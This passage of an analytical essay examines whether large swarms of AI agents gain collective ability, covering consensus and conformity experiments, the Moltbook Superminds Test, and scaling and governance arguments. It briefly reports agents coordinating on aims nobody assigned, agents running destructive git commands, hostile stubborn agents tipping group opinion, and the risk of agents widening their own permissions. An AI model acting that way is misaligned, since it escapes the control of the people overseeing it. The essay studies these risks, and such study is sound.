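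A few lines of ordinary code could count the letters and announce a winner, so reaching agreement here takes very little ability. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the study, compares the 1,000 agents with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly maintain social ties. No people took part in the experiment, and maintaining social ties is a different task from picking a letter off a list. De Marzo is more careful in an interview with Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. He calls majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself", and adds that it does not show whether agents can divide work.

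### Shared names without a shared goal

In that experiment, every agent could see the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested agents that met only in pairs. Each agent picked a name from a list of ten without knowing its partner's choice. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. The agents therefore had a reason to match their partners, but no reason to seek a name for the whole group.

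Groups of 24 agents settled on one name by about the fifteenth round with three of the four models, and took longer with the weakest, Llama 2. Groups of 200 agreed at a similar speed. In one test with two names, agents running Llama 3.1 kept their name after 99.4% of successes and switched after 97.3% of failures. Agreement spreads because a name that is slightly ahead succeeds more often, so more agents keep it.

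Random pairing probably matters here because it stops agents from settling into separate neighbourhoods. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents could communicate only with fixed neighbours, and none of those groups reached a consensus. Most agents were surrounded by others that agreed with them, so they had no reason to change. A real swarm could get stuck in the same way if each agent reads only its own part of the work.

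The winning names were not random either. Llama 3.1 agents showed no significant preference between the letters Q and M at first, but by their third meeting they chose M about 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to histories that were identical except that the two letters were swapped. Testing one agent with an empty memory would have missed this. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that groups can even reverse the preferences of individual agents. Individual Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay".

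Flint and colleagues also simulated much larger groups, using choice probabilities they had measured in four models. As a group grew, the same word won more often, until it won every time the group reached agreement. For some models and words this happened with two agents, and for others only with around 10,000. More copies of a model therefore made the outcome more predictable, which does not help a group that needs several different ideas.

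The share of agents needed to overturn a name the group has settled on depends heavily on the model. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other name. With Llama 3 70B, 2% of the group was enough in one case, or one agent in a group of 48. With Llama 2, it could take 67%.

### Agreeing on something the members would not choose

Letters and names have no wrong answers. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave nine models 100 pairs of positions on subjects such as energy and social justice, where a model usually prefers one side. They added this preference, $h$, to the rule:

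$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big) + 1\right]$$

Suppose $\beta = 2$ and 95% of a group supports the position its members would not choose from an even start, so $m = -0.9$. With a weak preference of $h = 0.1$, new choices average $-0.92$ and the group stays where it is. With a stronger preference of $h = 0.4$, they average $-0.76$ and the group begins to move towards the position its members prefer. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get trapped, but the pair of renewable energy and fossil fuels did not.

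The paper warns that a small number of hostile agents can tip a group permanently, but its main example used a large number. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, and the 50 kept the new position after the 35 had left. When the topic was renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The agents saw only one another's positions, without reasons or evidence, so a group that can check arguments might escape the new position more easily.

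Conformity can also lead models to answer factual questions wrongly. Dolan describes a related study in which models made no mistakes when they compared the lengths of lines alone. They began to give wrong answers when the prompt said that others had done so, especially if the others were called "scientists" or "judges".

These experiments supply a mechanism for an argument in the network scientist Petter Holme's blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. Holme was replying to the idea that agents will become collectively superintelligent because people achieve more together than alone. He points out that people also make each other more foolish, and that the two effects might now roughly cancel out. If so, agents that learned from human knowledge would face the same "wall of stupidity" as the people who produced it.

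Holme suggests this as a possibility and has not measured either effect. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are evidence against a general wall, since agents have gone well beyond what people had proved. Holme also doubts that arguments from human society, including his own, will stay useful as AI develops. That doubt also applies to the comparison with Dunbar's number.

### Moltbook and the Superminds Test

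Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, works like the discussion site Reddit, but its users are AI agents. Their owners write their instructions, and the agents then post, comment and vote. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, used it to find out whether a very large group becomes intelligent without anyone organising it. They count a group as collectively intelligent if its result $g$ beats the best result $f_i$ that any member achieves alone:

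$$g > \max_i f_i$$

The researchers placed their own agents on Moltbook, disguised as ordinary users, and had them post three kinds of problem. The first came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The second was school arithmetic with the facts spread over several comments. For example, a post might be a question about how many points a basketball player scored in four years, with 40 games a year in one comment and 21 points a game in another. For the third, other agents only had to continue a count.

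| Problem | Posts | Posts without a reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer under 4 posts |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts correct |
| Continuing a count | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies correct |

On the exam questions, at least one comment gave the right answer on 0.19% of posts, and the discussion as a whole reached it on 0.14%. GPT-5.2 alone answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Nearly all of this gap arose because most posts drew no comments. On the 35 questions that drew comments, Moltbook's agents found 4 correct answers, GPT-5.2 found 5 and Sonnet 4.6 found 7. These differences are too small to show that discussion made the agents less accurate, but the results show no benefit from it either. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

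The arithmetic posts are more informative, because agents seldom tried to combine the scattered facts but nearly always succeeded when they did. Moltbook does not require agents to read posts, answer them or return to a discussion, and the exam questions offered no reward for doing so. The models working alone had to answer every question. The test therefore shows that problem-solving did not arise by itself, but not what the same agents could do if asked to work together.

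There were also probably fewer than two million agents there to reply. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents posted or commented in the first eight months. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 around the launch and later fell by more than 90%. They also cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which traced 1.5 million registered accounts to about 17,000 people.

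Their totals suggest that the exam questions drew unusually few comments. They averaged 0.05 each, while posts on Moltbook averaged 4.7, or about 1.8 without the 0.5% of posts that had at least 100 comments. But ordinary discussions were shallow too. Among those with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had three levels, and it hardly grew as more agents joined. Popular posts attracted more direct replies to the original post, but few long exchanges in which one agent could correct or extend another's work.

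In other respects Moltbook looked much like a human network. A few posts received most of the attention, and interest in a post faded about as fast as on Twitter. These patterns are poor evidence of ability, because they appeared on a site where most attempts to start a count failed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also found little sign that agents had lasting effects on one another's behaviour.

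*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) attributes the bottleneck to the agents' pattern of interaction, a "parallel monologue", rather than to their ability. This fits the arithmetic results. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that the pattern arose because Moltbook gave its agents no task that their conversations had to serve. This explanation is plausible but untested. An experiment could test it by giving the same agents a problem to solve and a reward for solving it, while leaving the rest of the site unchanged.

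### Agreement, coordination and joint problem-solving

Agreement means only that agents make the same choice. The groups that picked a letter reached agreement by copying the majority, and the groups stuck in a position their members did not favour reached it equally well.

Agents coordinate spontaneously when they adjust to each other without anyone arranging it. This may require them to act differently from one another, as in the number-guessing game that Riedl used to measure synergy. The coordination does not have to serve the people who started the agents. *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI test agents that had started separately came to coordinate on aims nobody had assigned.

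A group solves a problem jointly only if it reaches a result that its best member could not have reached alone, and a fair test must also account for the group's extra computation. The members don't have to agree, because one right answer is enough if a proof checker can verify it. Developers have to test a swarm on problems to find out whether it can solve them, because neither agreement nor unprompted coordination shows that it can.

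## What follows for the future abilities of agent systems

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group had about 10,000 agents, and much larger groups will soon be possible. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the AI hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Forecasts of what such groups could do depend mostly on how much another agent adds to a group that already has thousands.

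Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that human-level general intelligence may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They compare this to earlier transitions in evolution, such as the origin of multicellular organisms. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, likewise thinks the frontier of AI is what a colony of models can accomplish together. Both forecasts assume that a group can gain abilities its members lack. Pappu and colleagues' mixed team provides some evidence for this in mathematics, but Moltbook provides none.

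*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) offers a reason to expect more from future groups of agents. Social scientists have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy and structured disagreement affect a group's performance, and AI researchers have used almost none of this work. Developers could use the findings as a list of options for a search or training process to try, rather than writing them into agents as rules, which Sutton advised against.

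### More speed, or harder problems

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam expects much less. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly help by solving many problems sooner. In experiments on harder problems, the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing those problems up.

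Naam argues against forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, producing better systems that improve it faster still. These forecasts usually assume that $N$ researchers working in parallel produce $N^k$ times as much as one. The exponent $k$ is 1 if nothing is lost and smaller if researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. Economists call $k$ the "stepping on toes" parameter. The table gives output as a multiple of one agent's.

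| Agents | $k = 0.7$ | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25× | 10× | 2.5× |
| 10,000 | 631× | 100× | 6.3× |
| 1,000,000 | 15,849× | 1,000× | 16× |

Toby Ord's analysis, which Clark quotes, found that using ten times the agents had the same effect as using three to five times the tokens, which puts $k$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. Finishing $s$ times as fast takes $s^{1/k}$ agents. At $k = 0.5$, a tenfold speedup takes 100 agents and ten times the tokens. At $k = 0.2$, it takes 100,000 agents and 10,000 times the tokens.

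Ord had hoped for a lower value, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely. Naam reaches a more sceptical conclusion by comparing curves of how well groups of agents did on harder problems in experiments with the curves assumed in forecasts of an explosion. He scales every curve so that the gain from one agent to ten counts as one unit, then extends them to a billion agents. The gap becomes enormous because a billion agents gain about 14,600 units if output grows as $N^{0.5}$, but only 9 if each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount.

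Some of this gap may come from measuring different things. Suppose a test score rises by $b$ points whenever one agent gets ten times the computation, and that $N$ agents are worth $N^k$ times the computation of one. The group's score is then

$$\text{score}(N) = \text{score}(1) + b\,k\,\log_{10} N$$

The score rises by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in agents, even though the group's effective computation grows as a power of the number of agents. A slowly rising score is therefore consistent with the forecasters' assumption. Testing that assumption would require measuring either research progress or how much computation a single agent needs to match the group.

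Speed and difficulty are also hard to separate in practice. One agent would have needed about a century to write as much as OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes. If the problem required that much work, the group's speed made it solvable within a human lifetime.

Naam also uses a figure from OpenAI, which he discussed in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). OpenAI's researchers each used 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If tokens stood for parallel workers and experiments for output, $k$ would be about 0.1.

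That is probably too low, because experiments need chips as well as agents. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about once a month. At that rate, a 124-fold rise takes seven months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's spending on computation grows about threefold a year, or 1.9 times in seven months. The researchers may therefore have had plenty of agents to design experiments but too few chips to run them. The count also doesn't show whether the experiments became larger or better. The figure is good evidence that using more tokens does not by itself speed up research proportionally, but weak evidence about how well agents work together.

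Naam accepts that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the returns could change. He would reconsider if agents became much better at working on hard problems in parallel, though he thinks this may depend on the structure of machine-learning problems. He proposes measures to track and makes predictions about a natural experiment using data Anthropic had just released. The most useful evidence would come from giving one fixed model to groups of different sizes and finding the hardest problems each group can solve.

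Noah Smith republished the essay in his newsletter Noahpinion. In his introduction, he wrote that he found the argument interesting but was not sure how much it mattered while the underlying models kept improving, with or without swarms.

*Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that lends Smith some support. Four agents had to choose between options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one or a few agents knew the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups from most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36% of runs, but groups running Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A better model largely overcame a problem that developers might otherwise have tried to solve with rules for discussion, though nobody knows why Mythos 5 did so well.

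Smith's reply works well for predicting what next year's systems will be able to do. It is less convincing about an intelligence explosion, because models improve through research, and AI companies are giving more of that research to agents. If a million agents do research only slightly faster than a thousand, the extra agents will not make models improve much faster.

### A ceiling on parallel research

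In the $N^k$ model, adding enough agents always doubles output. At $k = 0.5$, this takes four times as many agents, however many there are already. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. His argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A company that doubles everything in its factories can make at least twice as many robots by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm.

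Nor could any number of today's engineers, using today's tools, double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds, so research has a critical path too. Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the usual model:

$$E = \min(R, P)$$

Here $R$ is the research effort available, $P$ is the most that current methods can use at once, and $E$ is the effective effort. Trammell calls the methods that determine $P$ parallelisation technology. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise $P$, because engineers could test many changes at the same time. Trammell's own example is Anthropic's agent teams. Cursor's redesigned swarm is another, since it got more work from the same models in the same time. In Chai's simulated searches, $P$ was only about 30 agents, although a laboratory could run many such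 searches at once.

An intelligence explosion then depends on how fast $P$ rises. In a hypothetical example, each doubling in the quality of AI algorithms lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. The first doubling takes 12 months, progress is proportional to $E$, and the laboratory can use all its researchers at first.

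| How fast $P$ improves | Rise in $P$ per doubling | Months for each of the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | 2× or more | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Explosion within 4 years |
| Slower than research effort, but faster than ideas get harder to find | 1.7× | 12, 10.6, 9.3, 8.2 | Explosion within 8.5 years |
| Only as fast as ideas get harder to find | 1.5× | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady growth |

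The rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. In the first two, doubling times shrink so fast that the equations give infinitely many doublings by the date in the last column, though some physical limit would stop this earlier. In the third, automation may still raise the growth rate once, but growth does not keep accelerating. If $P$ rose by less than 1.5 times per doubling, progress would slow.

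Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion, but objects to forecasts that estimate how fast the number of AI researchers will grow without accounting for how fast laboratories will learn to use them.

Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling for AI research. The first is that some calculations in every training run can start only after earlier ones finish, so more chips do not shorten that part of the run, although faster chips do. The second is that researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from one another's results and combine them. Agents have an advantage in this because a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of education. This could raise $P$ a great deal, but only once. Identical copies also share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics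 more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

This argument makes the Bitter Lesson more important than the small differences between teams on most benchmarks suggest. If people have to find and fix each fault in how agents cooperate, $P$ rises only as fast as they can do that work, and the second or third case looks more likely. If agents trained to work together keep improving as computation grows, $P$ might keep pace with $R$, as in the first case. Moonshot's agents did more work in parallel as their training continued, but nobody has shown that this kind of improvement extends to research.

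Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, then measure how much that size changes with better coordination tools. Comparing hand-written tools with trained ones in the same experiment would also test whether learned organisation scales better.

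### More computation, but not always cheaper

Sutton's argument rests on computation becoming ever cheaper. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. The number of simple calculations chips can do grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of that capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart explain in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that performance in running models can improve much more than raw calculation speed.

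If growth continued at that rate, the same share of the world's computing capacity that can run 10,000 agents today could run a million in three years. But according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Diminishing returns reduce the benefit further. Putting 4.6 times as many agents on one problem raises output 2.1-fold at $k = 0.5$ and 1.4-fold at $k = 0.2$.

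Capacity can also grow because companies spend more, even if computation doesn't get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation is quadrupling each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, which could keep prices high or force companies to ration access.

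The price of a fixed level of performance is still falling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that found it falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Sutton's premise is therefore most likely to hold for work that last year's models could already do, but a company that wants thousands of agents running the newest model has to compete for scarce chips.

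A shortage of chips makes large swarms harder to justify. At $k = 0.5$, a hundred agents produce ten times as much as one agent if they all work on the same problem, and a hundred times as much if each works on a separate one. A company short of chips would therefore do better to spread its agents over many jobs, unless one job is urgent or far more valuable than the rest. It also has a reason to keep hand-written rules that save tokens, even if better models will eventually make those rules unnecessary.

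### Rules that fade and rules that people choose

Some rules make up for a model's weaknesses. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes a system for large groups of agents that Clement Pang spent six months building. Models often stop early because they wrongly judge the job finished, so the system hints to them when one completed task has made others possible. A model that kept better track of the remaining work would not need the hint, and Pang warned that such advice ages poorly.

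Other rules express what people want. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether people would still want a rule if the agents never made mistakes. The company that wanted a security audit might have four rules:

| Rule | Would the company want it if agents made no mistakes? |
|---|---|
| Remind agents which files they have not read | No |
| Have a second agent check every fault | No |
| Never test an attack on customers' live accounts | Probably, because customers have not agreed to it |
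| Let a named manager decide when to tell customers | Yes, if the company wants a person to answer for the decision |

The Bitter Lesson concerns the first two rules. It compares ways of reaching a goal, and more computation cannot determine which goal people should have. In the sepsis task, no program could meet both the target for catching cases and the limit on cost. A better model might find the program that saves the most patients for any given budget, but someone still has to set the budget. Appointing a safety lead in that experiment reduced the diffusion of responsibility, which better training might also do, and settled which agent was responsible for safety.

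Some developers already separate the two kinds of rule. In Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a feature of its Antigravity coding tool, agents split a task among themselves, coordinate on a message board and have a verifier check their work. Google handles permissions and file access in a separate part of the product. 虎嗅网's *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026), an article in Chinese, predicts that working systems will keep goals, budgets, permissions and responsibility at the centre and leave local exploration to the agents.

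But people can delegate many of these choices too, as owners do when they hire managers. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* describes a system in which a person states only an objective and the system creates the agents, including one that checks the plan against regional data laws. People still choose the objective and make the laws, while an agent works out what both require in a particular case.

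Large swarms make some delegation hard to avoid. If 10,000 agents each asked for permission once a day and a person needed one minute to answer each request, answering would take 167 hours, a full working day for about 21 people. Written permissions are also incomplete. Sumner banned the git commands that wrecked the first run of the Bun rewrite only after agents had used them. A model trained on thousands of a manager's past decisions might handle unforeseen cases better than any written list, for the same reason that learned features replaced hand-designed ones in image recognition.

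Such a model would predict what the manager would decide. The company could test this by comparing the model's answers with the manager's, but the comparison would not show whether the manager's decisions were good or whether the manager had the right to make them. Someone also has to give the agents their authority and be able to take it back. If agents could widen their own permissions without limit, the permissions would not restrain them. A company can let an agent decide when to warn customers about a fault, but the company is still responsible if the warning comes too late.

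Delegation is harder still when agents belong to different owners. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that safety will then depend on the shared world the agents work in, as well as on each model's behaviour. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects agents that bargain for different people to help set prices and conventions, and so to help make rules without anyone explicitly giving them that role. No single owner's instructions cover the result. Baronchelli would divide power over such systems among several institutions, as happens in markets, so that anyone harmed by an outcome many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to correct it.
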